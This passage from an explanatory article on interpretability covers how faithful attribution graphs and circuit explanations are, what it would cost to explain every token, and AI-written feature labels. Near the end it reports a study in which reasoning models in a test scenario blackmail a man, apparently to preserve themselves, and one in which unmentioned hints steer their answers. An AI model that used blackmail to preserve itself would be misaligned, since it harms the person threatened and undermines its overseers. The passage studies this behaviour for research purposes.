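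The errors are also uneven across layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the features left less than 4% of the variance in the last layer's MLP output unexplained, but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. The errors from those layers carry into all later layers.

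### Scores for a single graph

On a single prompt, the local replacement model adds the errors back as error nodes. Researchers can then measure how much of the prediction depends on these nodes. As in pruning, let $\hat{A}_{v,u}$ be the share of node *v*'s input that comes from node *u*, and let $B_{t,u}$ be the total influence of *u* on the logit *t* over all paths. The two standard scores are

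$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\, \in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,e} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}, \quad f_v = \sum_{u\, \notin\, \text{errors}} \hat{A}_{v,u}$$

The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the share of direct input to each feature and to the logit that does not come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes.

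In the invented "DAG" example, the error node supplied 0.7 of the 5.6 units of input to the "DA" feature, so its $f_v$ is 0.875. Suppose the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each get 90% of their input from tokens and 10% from errors. Errors then account for 19% of the influence on the logit, with 10% coming through the "DA" feature and 9% through the word features, so the replacement score is 0.81. The completeness score is 0.93.

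The gap widens in deeper graphs. If every step loses 10% of the influence to errors, completeness stays at 0.9, but after five steps only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence still leads back to the prompt. Zhuo and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern. The table also includes a graph from Ameisen and colleagues, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", and approximate results from *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders.

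| Source | Model and prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, one prompt, pruned graph | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, average of 100 prompts | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 0.95 |

The rows differ in model, prompts and pruning, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Zhuo and colleagues chose their prompts much as Anthropic did, keeping only tokens that the model predicted correctly but not too easily.

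A high replacement score does not require good features. Of the four transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues tested, the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 active features per token while the best one used 360. With more active features, more influence can pass through features instead of error nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski give the extreme case of a graph that contains every neuron, which has no error nodes and scores a perfect 1.0 but would be unreadable.

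Low scores are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had triggered the refusal.

Whether a person learns anything from a graph is a separate question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, on prompts they had picked, so the rate for randomly chosen tokens could be quite different. Their estimate also predates the methods for tracing attention, which fixed some of the failures. Zhuo and colleagues' newer evaluation scores graphs but does not count how many a person understood.

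### An exact copy with a different mechanism

The local replacement model always gives the original model's output on its own prompt. If $f$ is an MLP block, $T$ is its substitute and $x_0$ is the block's input on that prompt, the local version of the block is

$$g(x) = T(x) + \left[f(x_0) - T(x_0)\right]$$

The bracket is the fixed error correction. When $x = x_0$, the two $T$ terms cancel and leave $f(x_0)$, whatever $T$ is. Suppose the real block doubles its input and the substitute adds 2 to it. For an input of 3, the block gives 6 and the substitute gives 5, so a correction of 1 makes them match exactly. If the input changes to 5, the block gives 10, but the local replacement gives 7 + 1 = 8.

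Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement gets its results in the same way as the model. A transcoder can diverge from the model in this respect even though it has to match the model's activity at every layer. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compares the matching requirement to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, though two such programs would probably be identical.

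The note's example is a layer that computes absolute values, which needs two neurons for each number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For the input (1, −2, 3), three ReLU neurons are active. If this input is very common in the training data, a transcoder can replace three active features with one that recognises the whole vector and outputs (1, 2, 3). This gives the correct absolute values with a lower sparsity loss. But the feature can only produce multiples of (1, 2, 3), so if −2 changes to −4, it cannot produce the correct answer, (1, 4, 3).

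*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) describes a related failure in a small logical network whose true circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder turned a multi-step chain into a sum of single steps. If A causes B and B causes C, for example, the transcoder can compute both B and C directly from A. A graph of the Dallas prompt would then link "Dallas" straight to "Austin" and leave out Texas. Common sparsity penalties encourage this because skipping a step can require fewer features. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

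### Intervention tests

The interventions on the acronym and Michael Jordan graphs tested a few chosen groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a systematic test on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn, measured how much every later feature changed in the original model, and compared the size of these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.72. Influence over all paths also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than direct edges alone or the strength of the feature's activation.

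A correlation of 0.72 means that an influential link in the graph usually corresponds to a real effect, but with many exceptions. The comparison also used only the size of each effect, so it did not test whether the graph correctly shows which features raise others and which suppress them.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects on all later activity. If $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ are the resulting changes at some layer in the two models, their similarity is

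$$\cos(\Delta, \Delta') = \frac{\Delta \cdot \Delta'}{\|\Delta\|\, \|\Delta'\|}$$

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees, and it fell steadily over later layers. The sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions, and larger transcoders did worse. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling factors are part of the cause, since the original model adjusts them when the residual stream grows. A graph is therefore more reliable about effects a few layers away than about effects many layers away.

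Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of single MLP blocks with their transcoders gave a lower figure, about 0.3 for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The neuron features alone reached this value, while all the others together reached only 0.05. In two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers were the least similar to any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary, but it fits what Lange and colleagues found in their small network.

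Interventions can also mislead in the other direction. In an analysis of circuit metrics for the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, Niels and Iván describe a circuit in which one part does a job and also suppresses a backup. If a researcher removes the active part, the backup takes over and the output barely changes, so the researcher might conclude that the active part did nothing.

### Removing everything outside the circuit

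If an explanation names all the parts that matter, the rest of the model should be dispensable. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested this on GPT-2 small with pairs of prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They ran the model on the first prompt but fed each part *v* the input

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{e = (u,v)} \left[ i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \right]$$

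Here $i_e$ is 1 if the connection from *u* to *v* belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, $z_u$ is the output of *u* in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the second prompt. Every connection outside the circuit therefore carries information about "key" instead of "keys". If the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit is sufficient for that behavior.

The score is Arora and colleagues' faithfulness ratio, except that a score of zero corresponds to the full model's performance on the second prompt. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that scored at least 0.85 with 1% to 2% of the model's 32,491 connections. They also showed that a circuit can share most of its parts with a published one and still score badly, so measuring overlap with a published circuit is a poor substitute for this test.

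The result depends on what replaces the missing activity. Niels and Iván describe a part that always outputs the same nonzero number. Setting it to zero breaks the model, but replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing. Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier research found these scores highly sensitive to such seemingly insignificant details.

Passing shows that the circuit is enough, but it may still omit parts that the model also uses, such as a backup. A well-known study of the "John and Mary" sentences therefore added two further requirements. If *C* is the circuit, *M* is the full model and *F* measures performance, the three are

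| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(C) - F(M) \rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every set of parts $K$ in the circuit |
| Minimality | for every part $v$ in the circuit there is a set $K$ for which $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is large |

$C \setminus K$ means the circuit without the parts in *K*. Completeness requires that removing *K* affect the circuit and the model in the same way. A circuit that lacks the backup fails this test, because removing the active part stops the circuit from working but not the model. Researchers test only a sample of subsets because nobody can check every *K*. A circuit with 12 parts has 4,096 subsets, and one with 200 has about 10⁶⁰.

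Published circuits have a mixed record on tests of this kind. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned the requirements for an idealised circuit into three statistical tests. The induction circuit passed two of them. For two other circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect, so the published versions included connections they didn't need. All the circuits still did far better than random selections of parts. *MIB* (2025) provides a shared benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods across four tasks and five models.

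### Causal scrubbing

In all these tests, the parts inside the circuit keep their real activity, so a circuit can pass even if the researcher has misunderstood what its parts do. Causal scrubbing tests that understanding. The researcher specifies what information each part carries. The software then replaces the part's activity with its activity on a different prompt, chosen at random from those on which the part should carry the same information. It does the same for each input to that part, choosing a separate random prompt each time. Parts that supposedly don't matter get their activity from any random prompt.

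The sparse model that closes strings has a neuron that supposedly carries only the type of quotation mark. To scrub it, one would run the model on a string that opens with a double mark, and give the neuron the value it had on some other string with a double mark, whatever that string said. If the description is right, the model should still close the string correctly. If the neuron also carried the length of the string, and later parts used it, the swap would scramble this information and the loss would rise. A common score is the share of the loss that survives the swaps:

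$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{random} - L_{scrubbed}}{L_{random} - L_{model}}$$

Here $L_{random}$ is the loss when all the activity comes from unrelated prompts. If $L_{random}$ is 3.0, the intact model's loss is 1.0 and the scrubbed model's loss is 1.5, the score is 0.75.

Passing the test is strong evidence that the parts carry no other information that matters for the task. Gao and colleagues concede that even their small circuits do not fully pass. But the test is only as strict as the description is specific. If a researcher says that a part depends on the entire prompt, the only matching prompt is the original, and the explanation passes without explaining anything.

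### Replacing activity with the written explanation

Causal scrubbing still uses activity that the model produced. A stricter test uses only the words of the explanation. A person or another AI model reads the description of a feature, such as "responds to the last word of a question", and predicts from the text alone how active the feature is at each token. The software puts these predictions in place of the real values and lets the model finish its computation:

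$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{simulated} - L_{model}}{L_{removed} - L_{model}}$$

The score is 1 if the predictions work as well as the real activity and 0 if they work no better than removing the feature.

A plausible description of a feature can wrongly predict when the feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they thought that one feature responded to sums ending in 5. Its activity on all 10,000 problems with numbers below 100 showed that it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The mistaken label would wrongly predict activity for 2 + 3. The researchers made many such errors with addition, where they could check every case, and they expect labels for vaguer topics, such as refusals, to be much less precise.

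Simulating one feature at a time is much easier than simulating them all. Suppose the description of each of the 10 million features in the 18-layer model's largest transcoder wrongly predicts activity on only one token in 100,000. Each token would then have about 100 false activations on average, more than the average of 88 real ones.

Most weights in the best sparse model failed even the simpler test that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied. In that test, a written rule only had to predict when a weight mattered, while every other weight kept working normally.

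### Loss measured in training compute

"Loss recovered" can make a poor explanation look good, because the comparison is with a model whose activity is nonsense. Another way to judge the remaining loss is to work out how much less training would have produced an equally bad model. Loss usually falls slowly and predictably as developers use more computing power for training, often approximately as a power law:

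$$L(C) = L_{model} \left( \frac{C}{C_{model}} \right)^{-\alpha} \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{C_{equivalent}}{C_{model}} = \left( \frac{L_{model}}{L_{explained}} \right)^{1/\alpha}$$

$C$ is the amount of training compute, and $L_{explained}$ is the loss when the explanation replaces the real activity. The table uses invented values of 0.05 for $\alpha$, 2.00 for the loss of the intact model, and 10 for the loss of a model with random activity.

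| Loss with the explanation in place | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 2.10 | 98.8% | 38% |
| 2.24 | 97.0% | 10% |

An explanation that recovers 97% of the loss would leave a model no better than one trained with a tenth of the compute. The remaining 3% matters because it contains most of what distinguishes a good model from a mediocre one. Even a very crude model can learn that "the" is common and that a full stop ends a sentence.

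Bushnaq and colleagues made a similar comparison for their weight decomposition, but their 12% figure refers to an earlier stage of the original model's training run. A model trained from the start with 12% of the compute might do better than the original model did at that stage, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the loss. The figures from the two kinds of comparison are therefore not interchangeable.

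The measure is also only an average, so if an explanation leaves out something the model does once in a million tokens, the loss barely changes, even if that behaviour is dangerous.

### A score of zero

Leo Gao, who defends the goal of full understanding, has written that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can think of. He does not list these metrics, but he recommends two general approaches: replacing activity with simulations based on explanations, and using causal scrubbing or a successor to it, in both cases without making the model's predictions worse.

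A score of zero could mean that a model running on its explanation does no better than one with the explained parts removed. On a test that allows no loss of performance, a zero could just mean that no explanation passes. In either case, researchers may still know a great deal about individual parts. For example, if an explanation consists of 1,000 descriptions, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.004%.

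Gao considers the situation healthy, since a field can measure progress for a long time if it is far from the top of its scale. He also sees an incentive problem, because researchers who adopt a stricter metric do more work for results that look no more impressive. If every explanation scores zero on a metric, researchers cannot use it to tell which of two explanations is better. They therefore have to make progress on weaker metrics, where scores can rise for the wrong reasons. Heap and colleagues, for example, found that features of random networks got good interpretability scores.

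### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Niels and Iván show that two different circuits can both pass the tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. In their example, part A solves the task alone, while two other parts always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. A alone passes all three tests. The circuit containing all three parts also passes, because removing only one of the cancelling parts ruins the answer. Testing the removal of groups as well as single parts would expose the unnecessary pair, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of parts.

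This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since A does the same thing in both circuits. Other rival explanations describe different procedures. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) used the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One can sort the list and check the result, or look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so one could tell almost nothing from their answers about which procedure they used.

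Sun and Toneva used networks' internal activity to test whether they followed the same procedure. They made variants of each network by changing parts that had no effect on its behaviour, then tested whether the network's activity was more similar to that of its variants than to that of another network. If it was not, they treated the two networks as using the same procedure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. On "John and Mary" sentences, the method also distinguished GPT-2 models from Pythia models, in line with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

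The method can show that two models probably work differently, but not how either one works. Sun and Toneva also cite a 2025 proof by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several procedures, and vice versa.

The choice of tool adds to the ambiguity. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* largely confirmed that cross-layer transcoders find real structure, but also found hints that different tools divide the same mechanism differently. Some of these divisions may be equally good descriptions, just as one can describe a route by its streets or by its compass directions. Others contradict each other. For example, one graph may link "Dallas" to "Austin" through Texas, which implies that suppressing Texas will change the answer, while another links them directly, which implies that it won't.

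Researchers can decide between contradictory explanations by finding a case where they predict different results. Gao and colleagues did this with long nested lists, which the model should get wrong if it averages brackets but not if it counts them. An explanation of a single prediction is harder to test this way because it doesn't cover other prompts, so researchers can only compare competing explanations by intervening on that one forward pass.

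## How much work would it take to explain every token?

Testing one explanation by intervention can take many runs of the model, and one chatbot reply can contain a thousand predictions. The work also grows faster than the number of tokens, because each prediction can depend on all the text before it.

### A worked estimate

Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP block of 14,336 neurons. Suppose it receives a 100-token prompt and writes a 1,000-token reply.

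The first step is to record the model's activity. At each position, the inputs to all the attention and MLP blocks total 262,144 numbers, and the neuron activations add 458,752. Each of the 1,024 heads also has one attention weight for every position it can attend to. That makes about 77 million numbers for the first token of the reply and 1.4 billion for the whole reply, or 2.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. Activity at earlier positions doesn't change when the model adds a token, so the software records it only once, which keeps the total manageable.

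Attribution graphs grow faster. Assume 100 active features per position, slightly more than the average that Ameisen and colleagues measured in their 18-layer model. An edge can run from any feature to any feature in a later layer, at the same position or a later one. With features spread evenly over layers and positions, about a quarter of all ordered pairs qualify, so a text of *n* tokens has

$$\text{edges} \approx \frac{(100n)^2}{4} = 2{,}500\, n^2$$

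A 20-token prompt gives a million edges, consistent with the millions that Ameisen and colleagues report for short prompts. The graph for the first token of the reply has 25 million edges, and the graph for the last has 3 billion. The graphs overlap heavily, because the edges between earlier features also stay the same. The 1,000 graphs have 1.1 trillion edges if counted separately, but the last graph contains nearly all the distinct ones.

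| | First token of the reply | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers recorded | 77 million | 1.4 billion |
| Active features | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| Edges between features | 25 million | 3 billion |
| Computing time for graphs | 1–2 minutes | 17–33 hours |
| Nodes after pruning | 300 | 300,000 |
| Edges after pruning | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Reading time | 3 hours | 3,000 hours |

The last four rows multiply the figure for one token by 1,000, so a node is counted once for each graph it appears in. The computing time comes from the 14-billion-parameter model in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where the software traced back from at most 7,500 features. That limit covers three quarters of the active features for the first token of the reply but only 7% for the last. Researchers also don't usually build graphs for long texts. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge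 whether generated code is correct, kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

Before computing any graphs, someone has to train a transcoder, once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

A person takes far longer to read a circuit than a computer takes to compute it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours per token, a reply of about 1,000 tokens would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. If a service produced a million such replies a day, reading the circuits for each day's replies would take about 1.5 million working years.

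Three hours is also a short time to read a pruned graph, which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A reader who spent one minute on each of 300 nodes and one second on each of 20,000 edges would need more than ten hours. Anthropic's figure of a few hours is presumably enough only if the reader skips most of the edges.

The estimate may be too high, since neighbouring tokens share many features and some tokens are routine. It may also be too low, since graphs for tokens late in the reply are much larger, and hours of reading don't always produce an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the true figure were a hundredth of the estimate, explaining one reply would still take 30 hours.

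### How much of the model does one token need?

Most of a model's operations hardly affect any one prediction. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how few operations are enough to reproduce a prediction. They studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 Wikipedia passages averaging 40 words.

Their graph has the same kinds of nodes and edges as the information flow routes of Ferrando and Voita, with a separate edge for each head and pair of positions. It contains no learned features. For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, a 100-token input gives 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. A 1,000-token input gives about 497 million edges.

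The importance of an edge *e* is its share of everything that enters the same node:

$$I(e) = \frac{\|v_e\|_1}{\sum_{e'} \|v_{e'}\|_1}$$

Here $v_e$ is the vector that the edge carries, and the sum runs over all edges into the node. A greedy search starts from the final state of the last token and adds the most important edge leading into it. The edges into that edge's source node then become candidates, and the search keeps adding the most important candidate until it reaches a fixed number of edges. Kervadec and colleagues call the result a trace. They collected traces of 26 sizes for each passage, from 0.001% to 80% of the graph, for a total of about 1.3 million.

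To test a trace, they set every edge outside it to zero, ran the model and compared the new distribution $\hat{P}$ with the original $P$:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y} \left| P(y) - \hat{P}(y) \right|$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common.

| Share of the graph | Edges for a 100-token input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Fewer than 500 | Large errors |
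| About 0.1% | 5,000 | Recovers the likeliest token |
| About 1% | 50,000 | Recovers the top 40% to 60% of the probability |
| Above 1% | More than 50,000 | Slow improvement; going beyond 60% takes about ten times as many edges |

How much work an explanation takes therefore depends heavily on what it has to explain. If a model always outputs its most likely token, a trace of 0.1% may be enough. But chatbots often sample from the distribution, so the output may be the third most likely token, and a trace that recovers only the most likely one doesn't explain it.

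The small traces have much in common. In Qwen3-14B-Base, about 80% of the edges in a 0.1% trace came from the earlier layers, and a fifth of the model's components supplied 80% of the edges across all passages. Researchers could presumably reuse what they learn about these components. Larger traces include more of the later layers, more attention heads, and a wider range of components.

Harder predictions tend to need larger traces. Kervadec and colleagues gave each passage a density score, which is high if the error stays large until the trace includes much of the graph. The score was higher when the model was less certain of the next token, but the correlation averaged only 0.22 across the ten models. The score was lower when the most likely token was a common word, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.22. Rare words would therefore probably take more work to explain, but these correlations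 are too weak to predict the work for a particular token with much confidence.

These percentages depend on the search method. The search ranks edges by size, but a large vector may have little effect on the output, so a better method might find smaller traces that work equally well. Setting edges to zero can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Still, when the researchers removed the attention and MLP edges of a trace and kept everything else, the prediction quickly broke down at trace sizes above 0.01%, so the traces do contain operations that matter.

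Even a perfect trace, like an information flow route, leaves out what each head moved and why. It can also be very large, since 0.1% of the graph for a 1,000-token input would be about half a million edges.

### AI models as explainers

Labels are the easiest part of the work to reuse, because one description of a neuron can be used to explain every prediction the neuron contributes to. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used an 8-billion-parameter model to describe every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. The model has 458,752 neurons, so a person who spent a minute on each would need almost four years of full-time work.

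A general label doesn't show what a neuron contributed to a particular prediction, and a reader still has to sort hundreds of neurons into groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated these steps as well. For each neuron in a graph, their software calculates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each leading logit. It then compares every pair of neurons:

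$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here *a* is the similarity of the two neurons' inputs and *b* is the similarity of their effects on the output, with negative values set to zero. Two neurons with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.9 score 0.9, but if *b* is 0.1, they score 0.18. This mostly keeps neurons with opposite effects out of the same group. The software averages the scores over many prompts and groups similar neurons, but the researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

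A language model then writes several candidate descriptions of each group. A simulator uses each description to predict the group's input or output values, and the software keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real ones. Arora and colleagues compared the results with an expert's descriptions of eight groups from the Dallas circuit. The average correlation scores for inputs were 0.774 for the AI descriptions and 0.779 for the expert's. For outputs, they were 0.812 and 0.648. The comparison favoured the AI because the software picked the best of 20 attempts using the same score that decided the result. Even so, on the inputs of the "say Austin" group, the AI scored 0.437 and the expert 0.665.

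Arora and colleagues also traced a prompt that led Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice 28% of the time. In the prompt, the user complains about "ridiculous" advice, mentions five leftover pills and asks which to take next. Suppressing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful answers to 88%, which is consistent with the label.

Labels were poor guides to the roles of at least three of the five groups that the researchers highlight. Suppressing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers. If the label were accurate, they should have become more common. Suppressing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful answers to 56%, although the label suggests it should have fallen. Harmful answers also disappeared when the researchers suppressed "urgent medication reminders", a group that they suspect handles instruction-following in general.

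Another approach is to train a model to describe its own internal activity. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted the direction of a feature from Llama 3.1 8B into a copy of the model, as if it were a word in the prompt. They trained the copy to answer with the feature's existing label from Neuronpedia. On 1,550 features not used in training, an AI judge that agreed with people about 81% of the time scored the copy's answers 76 out of 100 for similarity to the existing labels.

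The copy had an advantage over most other models. When Li and colleagues asked for descriptions of the full residual stream instead of single features, predictions based on the copy's answers correlated at 0.50 with the real activity. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same task, reached 0.21, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached at most 0.34. But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, did about as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from similar internal activity.

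On the held-out features, predictions based on the copy's descriptions had a correlation of 0.45 with the real activity, accounting for about a fifth of its variation. The Neuronpedia labels used for training reached only 0.43, so matching them perfectly would still leave most of a feature's activity unexplained.

Some newer systems let AI agents revise their first explanation. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to test them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to split a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and revise the description of each. In three open models, its descriptions predicted the neurons' activity better than descriptions written in a single pass.

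Agents can also read whole graphs. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) gave off-the-shelf agents tools for examining attribution graphs and changing features. One task was to find information that a model had been trained not to reveal. On this and two other tasks, the agents did at least as well as specialised methods that did not use the graph. This suggests that AI can extract useful information from graphs without a person reading them. But an agent can succeed at such a task by finding one informative feature, while a full explanation of a token must explain every important node correctly.

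### Who checks explanations that nobody has read?

In many of these systems, one AI model writes an explanation and another grades it. In ADAG, Claude Haiku 4.5 did both jobs for the output descriptions, and a larger model wrote the summary that people see. The simulator also made its predictions on the same prompts the explainer used. A high score shows that a model can use the description to reconstruct the activity that the description was written to fit, but the description may still fail on new text or mislead a human reader.

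Low scores are ambiguous too, because the feature may be incoherent or the explainer may have missed its meaning. *DECODE* (2026) points out that learned features have no correct description to compare against. Human labels can't settle the matter, since people also make mistakes, as Ameisen and colleagues did with addition.

Interventions are a better test. For one pruned graph, switching off each of 300 nodes in turn takes 300 runs and shows how each node affects all the later ones. Doing this for the whole reply would take about 300,000 runs, which is feasible. But a label such as "Texas" also implies something about other prompts, so testing it takes many more experiments.

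*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tests claims about language models by intervening on freshly drawn pairs of prompts until the result is statistically certain enough. Of 223 claims, 220 passed, each after 32 to 45,000 interventions. Other claims stated that no smaller set of attention heads is enough for a task, and ruling out every pair of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. The largest model has 165,600 pairs of heads but almost 32 million sets of three, so this kind of proof quickly becomes impractical for larger circuits.

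Even simple checks can take more computing time than finding the explanation. Kervadec and colleagues needed three hours to find the traces for 100 passages in a 13-billion-parameter model, and 32 hours to test them on the same graphics chip. Testing the traces for all 5,000 passages took 66 days of computing time.

People could still check a random sample of AI-written labels. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share of wrong labels to within about five percentage points, however many labels there are. If 5% were wrong, a graph with 300 nodes would contain about 15 wrong labels. Sampling works much less well for rare errors. If one label in 10,000 hid something dangerous, a sample of 400 would have only a 4% chance of including one.

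## Do explanations of single tokens add up to an explanation of what a model does?

Even if every label in every attribution graph for a 1,000-token reply were correct, the graphs would explain only why each token was likely given the text before it. By the end of the reply, the model has written most of that text itself, but each graph treats all of it as input. Suppose the reply recommends the wrong drug because the model misread a lab value 800 tokens earlier. The graph for the drug's name may lead back to the misread value and stop there. To explain the recommendation, someone would also have to find out why the model misread the value, whether it could easily have written something else, and whether that would have changed its advice.

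### Sampling and forks

If a forward pass assigns a probability of 60% to "safe" and 40% to "unsafe", a graph can explain those probabilities, but nothing in the network explains why the sampling step then drew "safe".

Which token is drawn often hardly matters, as when the model picks "big" over "large". But *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that a few "forking tokens" change everything that follows. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example from a small Llama model solving a maths problem. After "There are 4 friends", the model's most likely next token was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the birthday host. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead, counted the host and got the right answer. A graph for the comma could explain why a comma was likely, but it could not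 show that the comma led to a wrong answer, because that depends on later passes.

Researchers look for forks by resampling. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, stopped a piece of written reasoning at each position *t*, tried every next token *w* with a probability of at least 5%, and had the model finish the text many times from there. The expected distribution of final answers at that position is

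$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_t^{(w)}$$

where $p(w \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of *w* given the text so far, and $o_t^{(w)}$ is the distribution of final answers among the continuations that begin with *w*. If "safe" leads to answer A 90% of the time and "unsafe" only 20%, the chance of A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%, before the draw. Afterwards it is either 90% or 20%.

Bigelow and colleagues applied this to 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. The distribution seemed to jump at almost every token when they used few samples, but with hundreds, most of the jumps turned out to be sampling noise. The distribution actually stayed nearly flat for long stretches, separated by a few sharp changes. Most tokens in these texts therefore need little attention from someone who only wants to explain the final answer.

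However, finding the important tokens takes a lot of computation. The experiment generated 1.77 billion tokens, about 9 million per question for each model. Statistical smoothing reduced the computation considerably, but at the largest forks it was slightly less accurate than the raw data. The method also needs countable outcomes, such as the answers A to D, and Bigelow and colleagues did not test it on open-ended tasks.

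### Decisions spread over many tokens

A model can settle on what to write well before writing it, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before starting the line. In longer texts, the decision may come many sentences before the action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 pieces of written reasoning that ended in blackmail, cut each one off before a given sentence, and had the model continue it 100 times.

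Models often return to an idea after someone has deleted it, which can make an important sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured each sentence's effect using only continuations in which its content never came back. Sentences about self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival takes precedence over ethics, had almost no effect on the decision, and their content was easy to remove. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the man a threat to expose him, had a larger effect. A complete graph for every token in the self-preservation sentences would therefore explain text that made little difference to what the model did.

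Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. In another experiment, prompts for multiple-choice questions included a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". Macar and colleagues selected 40 questions where a hint led the model to a wrong answer, and for each one a piece of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

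The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Models given the hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often. The graph for any one token might show only a slight effect of the hint, or none that stands out, even though the effects together changed the answer.

### Carrying attribution through generated text

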